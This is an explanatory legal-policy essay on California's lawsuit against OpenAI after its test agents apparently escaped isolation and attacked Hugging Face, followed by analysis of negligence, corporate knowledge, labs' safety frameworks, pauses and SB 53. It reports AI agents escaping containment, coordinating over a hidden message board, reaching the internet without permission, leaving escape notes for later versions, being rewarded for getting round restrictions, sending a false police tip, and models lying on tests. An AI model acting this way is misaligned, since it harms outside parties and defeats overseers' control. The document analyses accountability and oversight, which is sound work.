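California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could behave deceptively and destructively to complete a task.

OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It says the agents cooperated in unexpected ways and used previously unknown flaws in another company's software. These are fair points about the details, but OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could find unknown flaws, and the software that isolated them could have such flaws too. It had also trained the research model to persist and collaborate. A court can ask whether a reasonable company would have expected agents like these to try to get out. It need not ask whether OpenAI could have predicted the message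 board, just as Learned Hand did not require anyone to have foreseen the tanker's propeller.

OpenAI's training made this more likely. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and that they had done this more often as the run went on. However, it discovered the trend only when it reviewed the records after the attack. This is better evidence that OpenAI should have known about the problem than that it actually knew.

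### Autonomy is no defence

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame other people. OpenAI could argue that nobody could have predicted the agents' cooperation, or that the agents got out because of a supplier's faulty software. But it could not escape liability merely because no human told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

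The section refers to harm to the plaintiff, so OpenAI may argue that it does not apply when a state sues for penalties on behalf of the public. Even if that argument succeeds, the agents' autonomy would be a weak excuse, because California objects mainly to decisions that people made, such as running the tests without certain safeguards and restarting them on 7 July. The rule would matter more if a developer had taken every reasonable precaution, but that developer could still rely on its lack of fault.

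### A problem at every major laboratory

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company takes the problem seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office.

There is good evidence that the problem is widespread. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. On 9 October Anthropic also reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about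 unsolved murders, which the police system marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, and nothing it disclosed in October resembles 700 agents attacking one company for days. Still, a false murder tip could have done serious harm if a detective had believed it, so part of the difference may be luck. Anthropic's slow detection also suggests that OpenAI was not the only lab with poor monitoring.

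This helps OpenAI less than it might seem. If every major laboratory knew that agents might break out, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Hand held in 1932, in the case of the tugs without radios, that following common practice does not prove a company took reasonable care. And California's case depends largely on OpenAI's own promises to the public and how it handled the events of May, June and early July.

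Pusateri's complaint is stronger as a question about fairness. If the state sues only the company with the most visible accident, other companies may decide to disclose as little as possible. Bonta's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law.

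CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The Commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so like Bonta it can compare a company's promises with its conduct without having to prove recklessness.

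Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, had already gone to court in September. Unlike an attorney general, private groups in California can sue over a public nuisance only if it harmed them in some special way, and under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property. Hugging Face could meet both conditions much more easily than a campaigning organisation.

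### Ignored or missed?

Bonta's public statements have been less cautious than the complaint. At his press conference he said OpenAI had "knowingly tested" dangerous models without proper oversight. In his newsletter of 22 November he wrote that it had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Both phrases describe recklessness, but the complaint's "ignored or missed" could also describe negligence. The evidence differs from one warning to the next.

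In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the takeover in July did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. If so, that suggests the company had no reliable way of getting such reports to the people who could act on them.

The decision of 27 June is much better evidence that the risk was ignored. The staff on call had traced an alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the shared service both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They considered stopping the test but advised that this was unnecessary.

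The staff may have had an innocent reason. An agent taking a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, so some alarms will go off when nothing is wrong. On this view, the staff saw the facts but did not recognise the danger to outsiders, and their mistake would be negligent. However, agents working on separate tasks should not have been communicating with each other, and probing OpenAI's internal network was not part of the test.

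OpenAI responded to the takeover it discovered on 5 July by shutting down the service, cancelling the agents' credentials and telling the software's maker about the flaw. But it treated the break-in only as a software fault, even though the agents were likely to look for another one. The research model had been in training while agents had the unauthorised message board and internet access, and repairing the service did not change what the model had learned. Agents regained internet access a day after the tests restarted.

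Suppose that keeping the tests closed for another two weeks would have cost $5 million, and that an escape would cause $500 million of harm. Under Hand's formula, OpenAI should have waited if waiting would have cut the chance of an escape by more than one percentage point. Agents had just spent more than a week in control of the service meant to help contain them, so it is hard to see how anyone could have been confident that the reduction would be smaller. On the public evidence, restarting so soon looks negligent, but it looks reckless only if the people who approved it understood that the agents might escape again.

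OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment is a reason to take this excuse seriously. The excuse is strongest for the first notes in mid-May, in which agents asked each other for information and resources. By late May the message board had helped agents reach the internet. By 5 July OpenAI had seen agents take over part of its systems, and it didn't need hindsight to see that this was serious.

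### How a court decides what a company knew

Courts generally treat what an employee learns on the job as the company's knowledge if the employee ought to have passed it on, and California's Civil Code has a rule to this effect. Bonta could therefore argue that OpenAI had notice of the agents' internet access in May, even if the team that noticed it told nobody. That would help him show that OpenAI should have taken precautions, but not that anyone consciously accepted a risk.

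Adding together what different employees knew is more controversial. The best-known case allowing it is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by giving a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report withdrawals that large but did not. The judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and other employees knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeal court approved, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing knowledge among its staff.

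Other courts have resisted this idea. In a 2010 fraud case against a government contractor, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to find that the company had a guilty state of mind by combining what several employees innocently knew.

Suppose one researcher at OpenAI knew in May that agents had reached the internet, an engineer on call knew in June that they were cooperating, and a security manager knew in July that they could take over a server. Someone who knew all three facts could have come close to predicting the attack on Hugging Face. If the court follows the bank case, it could find that OpenAI knew all three, but if it follows the Washington court, it would not call OpenAI reckless unless some person had put enough of the facts together to see the danger.

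The Washington court's approach seems better for recklessness, because nobody can decide to accept a danger they have not recognised. Adding up the facts is fair for negligence, since a reasonable company would have collected them in one place. Using the Washington approach for recklessness gives companies some reason to keep their employees ignorant, which is the problem that wilful blindness addresses.

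The agents wrote down their reasoning as they worked, so OpenAI's computers held a record of the attack as it happened. Agents are not employees, and it would be strange to say that OpenAI knew something merely because an unread file contained it. But Perrier's argument about quick database searches applies here. The METR investigators had more than 1,000 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI, so no human team could have kept up with the logs. Automatic monitoring could have, and OpenAI already used it in its products. A company that could monitor its logs but doesn't has a poor excuse for missing what they contain.

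The seniority of the people who knew also matters. In California, a company owes punitive damages only if an officer, a director or a manager with real power over its policies was at fault or approved of the misconduct. Bonta has not asked for punitive damages, but a private plaintiff such as Hugging Face could. OpenAI's statement about what its leaders did not understand would then be an important part of its defence. Vidrine's junior rank spared BP punitive damages in a similar way.

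### What wilful blindness would add

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the usual American test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell him about the copying. The Court held that a wilfully blind person must believe that a fact is probably true and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Someone who does both is almost as blameworthy as someone who knows the fact.

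Poor monitoring alone does not meet this test. Bonta would need to show that somebody at OpenAI suspected that agents were escaping and chose not to find out. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from a group of state attorneys general, quotes reports that OpenAI's monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests, which might be evidence of this. The letter also quotes a report that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's restrictions.

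Culpability would depend on why the monitors were disconnected. If staff did it because the alarms kept interrupting their work and they did not want to know why, that would be close to wilful blindness. If they did it to save computing power, or because someone made a mistake in setting up the test, it would probably be negligence. OpenAI says it runs tests with fewer safeguards because it needs to measure a model's full ability. That is a sincere enough reason for removing the filters, but it does not justify turning off monitoring.

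### The evidence that would settle it

Bonta says OpenAI has answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If the case goes ahead, he will be able to demand internal messages and question employees under oath.

The most useful records would be those of the decision on 27 June. They should show whether the staff on call considered that agents might get out, whom they consulted and whether they knew about the internet access in May. Messages from the internal team that saw that access would show whether anyone had warned others about it and how they responded. The number of similar alerts the staff received that month would also help, because a real warning is easier to miss among many false ones.

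The court would want to know who approved the restart on 7 July, whether anyone objected and whether there was pressure to meet a deadline. The case for recklessness would be much stronger if OpenAI's internal rules required staff to stop a test after agents had broken out of their restrictions, and somebody who knew this let the test continue. Drafts of the company's public assurances could show whether the people who wrote them had heard about the earlier incidents.

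A few lines in an incident log might decide whether OpenAI was reckless. If someone wrote on 27 June that the agents could reach other companies but that the results were due, a judge could find that OpenAI had ignored the danger. If they wrote only that such activity was normal in a hacking test, OpenAI would have a good argument that its staff had missed the danger, as long as nobody had told them what happened in May.

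## How AI companies set and keep their own limits

Whether OpenAI's staff ignored a warning on 27 June depends partly on what the company's own rules told them to do. Most leading AI developers publish some of their rules in a safety framework, which describes the dangers they test for and what they will do at each level of danger. METR, the non-profit whose staff helped investigate the July attack, proposed these frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. Some laws now require large developers to have one, but the companies still choose most of the limits themselves and judge whether they have kept them.

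### From a danger to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. OpenAI first names the dangers: models that carry out cyberattacks, speed up AI research, or help people make biological or chemical weapons. It focuses on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each danger. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open a new one. Staff test the model to see whether it has reached either threshold. They try to bring out its full ability, because a model that would be dangerous with better tools or more attempts can look harmless in a weak test.

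A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, assesses the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

OpenAI first applied the Critical level, its highest threshold, in 2026. On 7 August it concluded that a new model, Astra, might have reached that level for cyberattacks, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards. A model can therefore be released even after reaching the highest threshold, just as Starship can launch despite a high chance of an explosion. But SpaceX must satisfy the FAA that the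 public is safe, while the decision to release a model is mainly OpenAI's own.

That last step is the weakest, because "sufficiently" is not quantified. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies had stated how much risk they would tolerate or what capabilities would make them pause development. The percentages depend on how the researchers weighted the criteria, but the missing conditions for a pause are a serious gap under any weighting.

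OpenAI's thresholds also required safeguards for a High model only at release, and the July attack happened earlier, during testing.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

The latest frameworks from OpenAI's two main rivals are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. All three companies leave the decision to their own people.

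| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule them | The board, which has a safety and security committee | The board | Only people within Google |
| What leaves room for an exception | A rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Some safeguards are only recommendations to the whole industry, and some promises depend on competitors | The internal body can judge the remaining risk acceptable |

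Anthropic shows outsiders the most of its reasoning. It publishes regular Risk Reports and has a procedure for external review of them. Google's arrangements are the least clear. An analysis of the April 2026 version of its safety framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section "thin" and finds limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

### Promises loosened and tightened

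OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. It had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version, the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models became more capable. It also said that before using the exception, it would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that releasing its own model would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether they are met.

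Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only with the safeguards required for that level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone whenever it lacks the strongest safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could hardly meet the highest requirements by itself. In exchange, it promised the Risk Reports and a public roadmap of its safety goals.

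Researchers at GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, cautiously welcomed the change. They wrote in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow in practice. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points seem right. A promise the company would abandon under pressure gives the public false comfort. But if a company's promise depends on what its competitors do, the public has little protection when all of them are moving fast.

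On 17 April 2026, Google raised the security its framework requires against model theft by insiders and well-funded criminal groups. That August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and admitted that it needed an approach beyond its existing framework.

### Safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI went further and called for developers to write structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has to show why the model will not do serious harm in a particular setting, whereas threshold tests measure what the model can do.

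The idea of a safety case comes from older industries. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Britain then required the operator of every offshore platform to give the regulator a safety case, and an operator cannot start work until the regulator accepts it.

For an AI training run, the main claim might be that the agents will not harm any computer outside the company. The developer could support it by arguing that the agents have no route to the internet, that monitors would detect an escape, and that staff could stop the run in time. Each argument needs evidence, such as results from a team that tried to break out or from a drill in which staff had to halt the run. OpenAI could not honestly have completed such a case for its July tests, because its staff had already seen agents reach the internet in May and the company had not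 turned on the monitoring that would have caught them.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that a type of aircraft that had flown for decades must be safe. A company that badly wants to train a model will also be tempted to assume it is safe, so it matters who reads the safety case. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms, Google DeepMind already requires an internal body to approve a safety case before wide release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as something the company is still building towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour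 that is hard to predict.

### OpenAI stops three times

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks.

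OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research. It said monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If running the agents for a set of tests costs $10 million, monitoring them adds about $2 million. If an escape would do $500 million of harm, the monitoring is worth buying under Hand's formula when it cuts the chance of an escape by more than 0.4 percentage points. The company also now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. Under that rule, the doubts of the staff on call on 27 June would have been a reason to stop the test.

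A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the kill switch had also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The new isolation was therefore inadequate, but OpenAI treated this escape as a reason to stop, which it had not done in June. The company has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

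Outsiders could do little to check either pause. In August OpenAI named nobody who had confirmed that the runs had stopped, and said only that it intended to involve external organisations. Lying about whether the runs had stopped would have been foolish, since so many employees knew. But employees can more easily confirm that a run stopped than that the company had good reasons to restart it.

In the third case, Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up that launch and had no replacement until GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

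This is better evidence of care than either pause, because OpenAI acted on a test result before any customer had been harmed. The decision also partly served its commercial interests, since businesses do not want an agent that deceives them. It rested on OpenAI's own tests and standards, so nobody outside the company could tell how far the model had fallen short or whether its replacement had passed comfortably.

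### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers must slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, though it still opposes a complete stop.

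Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses. Only seven weeks earlier, however, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had taken unauthorised actions on real websites. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Investors do not seem to have objected, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters.

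Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. One company's delay does little to postpone them if its rivals keep going, and Anthropic is continuing its own smaller-scale research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

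The estimate is reasonable evidence against the view that Anthropic has slowed the race, but it is a poor measure of whether the delay was a worthwhile precaution. Six more weeks of security work may be well worthwhile if they stop someone from stealing the model, even though the rest of the world reaches the same capabilities on almost the same date.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period to limit how fast AI can speed up its own development. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait postponed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The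 effect is larger than that of the training delay partly because the wait recurs with every new model. It is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks giving staff 14 days to study a new model before relying on it is almost nothing. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had read Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50. After the second essay, he revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). His criticism is convincing if the danger is close, but if it is further off, two weeks of study could still reveal a serious fault.

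Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic has a better answer than OpenAI had in August, because it is letting outside evaluators work inside the company permanently (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Evaluators with access like an employee's could see the training schedule from before the announcement and what the computers did in November and December.

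### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI wants the leading laboratories to agree on shared limits. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a cap on how far AI may exceed human abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The cap could rise over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before each increase. Altman and Brockman argue that even an AI with exactly the right aims might be beyond human control if people could not understand it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

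Such an agreement needs a yardstick. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*), which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

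If a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product would be 1/64 and the perplexity would be 4, the cube root of 64. This is the same perplexity as choosing each time among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the companies would agree not to go below a set perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were ready.

Perplexity has three advantages. It takes little compute to calculate, it changes smoothly as models improve, and a company can measure it before a model has learned to act as an agent. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that the limits would be based only partly on perplexity.

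On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued against a limit on perplexity. He said that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI had rewarded agents for getting round restrictions during this kind of training. A limit on perplexity might therefore lead companies to put more effort into the stage that produced the July attack.

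A developer could also easily game the test by making the model report less confident probabilities, which would raise its perplexity without changing its answers. Outside testers could make this harder if they had full access to the model and used text the developer had never seen. They would also have to measure perplexity per character, because companies divide text into pieces of different sizes.

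Even an honestly reported figure would limit a model's capability rather than the harm it could do. The FAA's limit on expected casualties accounts for the people under the rocket, but two models with the same perplexity could pose very different dangers, depending on their safeguards. OpenAI has given up nothing for the proposal so far, because nobody has agreed to a number. The proposal also came after the July attack and two weeks after California sued. The idea may still be a good one, but the timing is a reason to wait for a binding commitment before giving OpenAI much credit.

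### xAI publishes after release

On 9 July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, released Grok 4, then one of the most capable models available, without publishing any account of its safety tests. TechCrunch reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major laboratories. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working at OpenAI, called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Steven Adler, who formerly led tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, said he was concerned when companies did not publish the results of such tests.

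Marks and Barak worked for xAI's competitors, which had lapses of their own. Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, and OpenAI had issued none for GPT-4.1. But anyone could check the claim that xAI had published nothing. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, the charge of recklessness was too strong, because xAI had run the tests and only failed to publish them. Outsiders had no way to tell whether it had run them.

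In August 2025, about six weeks after releasing Grok 4, xAI published a safety framework and a report on the model. The framework set a numerical limit on dishonesty, which is rare. xAI would accept a model that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise states as true. Grok 4 lied 43 per cent of the time and passed. Precise limits are easier to check than vague ones, but this one allows a rate of lying that few people would tolerate in an employee.

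xAI has tended to fix problems after the public has noticed them. The day before Grok 4's release, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. The company apologised and blamed a change to its instructions that had been active for 16 hours. In January 2026 users got Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some that appeared to show children. Bonta opened an investigation. Musk said that users who made illegal content would face the consequences, and the company stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Image tools had an obvious potential for this kind of abuse, so xAI would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

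### When everyone omits the same precaution

Marks complained that xAI had broken with industry practice, a standard that courts also use. Learned Hand set out the limits of that standard in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the case of the tugs without working radios. Other tugs on the same route had received the storm warning and taken shelter.

The owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, because people in a trade know what is practical and what it costs. But a whole trade can lag behind, so he held that courts must make the final decision about what care requires. He found the owners liable because a radio was cheap and could save a crew.

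Publishing safety tests was already common among xAI's competitors in 2025, so a court could treat xAI's failure to publish them as some evidence of poor care. But a company that does everything its rivals do may still be negligent. Stelling and colleagues' figure of 52 per cent suggests that even the best current practices from all twelve frameworks combined fall well short of what other dangerous industries do. This comparison shows that matching competitors is a weak defence, though it does not prove that AI companies are careless, because the other industries have had decades to learn.

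Hand's reasoning also makes it important that someone adopts a precaution first. The tugs that had radios proved the precaution was available. OpenAI has done something similar by publishing the cost of its monitoring, because a competitor that leaves its agents unmonitored can no longer say that nobody knows how to monitor them or what it would cost. Amodei calls this kind of influence a "race to the top". He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

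Amodei also accepts that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Barbier took the same position on compliance when BP pointed to the federal minimum for cement.

### What a written limit proves

Suppose an AI company promises not to start a training run until an outside team has spent ten days trying, and failing, to break out of the isolated computers. The company keeps its promise, but the AI agents later escape by a route nobody had found. The promise is then evidence in the company's favor, because it shows that staff had thought about the danger and spent money on it.

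Suppose instead that the testers are still working on the sixth day, a competitor announces a new model, and a manager who knows the rule starts the run. If the agents escape, the same document becomes the main evidence against the company. It shows that the company recognised the danger and knew a practical precaution. Without it, a plaintiff would have to prove both from scattered emails, as the government did against BP. The manager could hardly claim not to have thought about an escape. Breaking the rule would still not automatically be reckless, since the manager might have had a good reason, such as evidence that the remaining tests were redundant.

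A company's public statements can also be used against it in court. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that building AI "too fast is reckless". If Anthropic cut short its own waiting period to keep up with a rival and an accident followed, a plaintiff's lawyer would quote that statement to the jury.

This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague limits. A company that promises to reduce a risk to an "acceptable level" can almost always say it kept its word. Courts can reduce this incentive by not treating every breach of an internal rule as negligence, since otherwise a company with strict rules would be worse off than one with none. They can also apply *The T.J. Hooper*, under which a company without a rule is still liable for omitting a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken.

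Companies also need to be able to change their limits, because a threshold chosen in 2023 may make little sense for a model trained in 2026. The timing of a change and the explanation for it help show whether the company is being reckless. Anthropic announced its change in February 2026 and gave its reasons, which critics could then dispute. A company would look more reckless if it relaxed a limit in the week that a model failed the test and told the public only after the release.

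## Laws that make AI companies look for danger and report it

A company can also appear to stay within its published limits by not running the test that would show it had crossed one. Recklessness requires awareness of a danger, so a developer that never investigates may be safer in court than one that investigates, finds something worrying and carries on. The rule on wilful blindness applies only to people who already suspect the truth. Some governments have therefore started to require the largest AI developers to look for certain dangers and report what they find. One such law, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026.

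### When it pays not to look

Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI companies from studying the risks of their own models. A company that tests carefully can show a jury the results as proof of reasonable care. But the same results may help a victim prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew it might. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. Lawyers have long seen this problem in toxic chemical cases.

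Suppose a model has a 1-in-5 chance of containing a flaw, and the flaw, if left unrepaired, has a 1-in-10 chance of doing $300 million of harm. Testing for the flaw costs $2 million and repairing it costs $5 million, so testing and any needed repair cost $3 million on average. Because this would prevent $6 million of expected harm, Learned Hand's formula requires it. But if the company didn't test and victims could prove their case only one time in three, it would expect to pay them $2 million, saving $1 million on average.

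Once the company has found the flaw, its own test report would help the victims win, so releasing the model unrepaired would expose it to at least $30 million in expected damages, far more than the cost of the repair. Liability therefore gives a company a much stronger reason to deal with the dangers it knows about than to look for others.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of how developers release models. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the logs may later show that a hacker used it. If anyone can download the model, victims will find it harder to prove which model the hacker used. The riskier kind of release thus leaves less evidence, although a court might find the decision to release the model that way negligent in itself.

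Car makers and chemical companies have similar incentives, but regulators can order them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan thinks the lack of a comparable regime matters more in AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Outside testers often depend on developers for model access, and many used to work for those companies. The field is small. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who has joined OpenAI, and another contributor who now works at the state office that receives incident reports.

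Legislators could change the rules on damages. Ramakrishnan considers making developers pay extra if they failed to investigate a harm they caused or had never hired independent evaluators, but he doubts that this would be enough. A developer already facing ruinous claims might gamble on a rushed new model, since its shareholders would have little left to lose. He concludes that officials or independent experts need legal power to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are investigating and reducing their risks.

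He doesn't measure how much the fear of lawsuits reduces testing, and AI companies do publish some unflattering results. But recent events fit his argument. California's attorney general put OpenAI's own count of its losses of control near the start of his complaint, and lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed.

### Which developers and which dangers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This total includes later training as well as the original run. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold, with 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total.

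Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A chatbot that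 gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside the definition.

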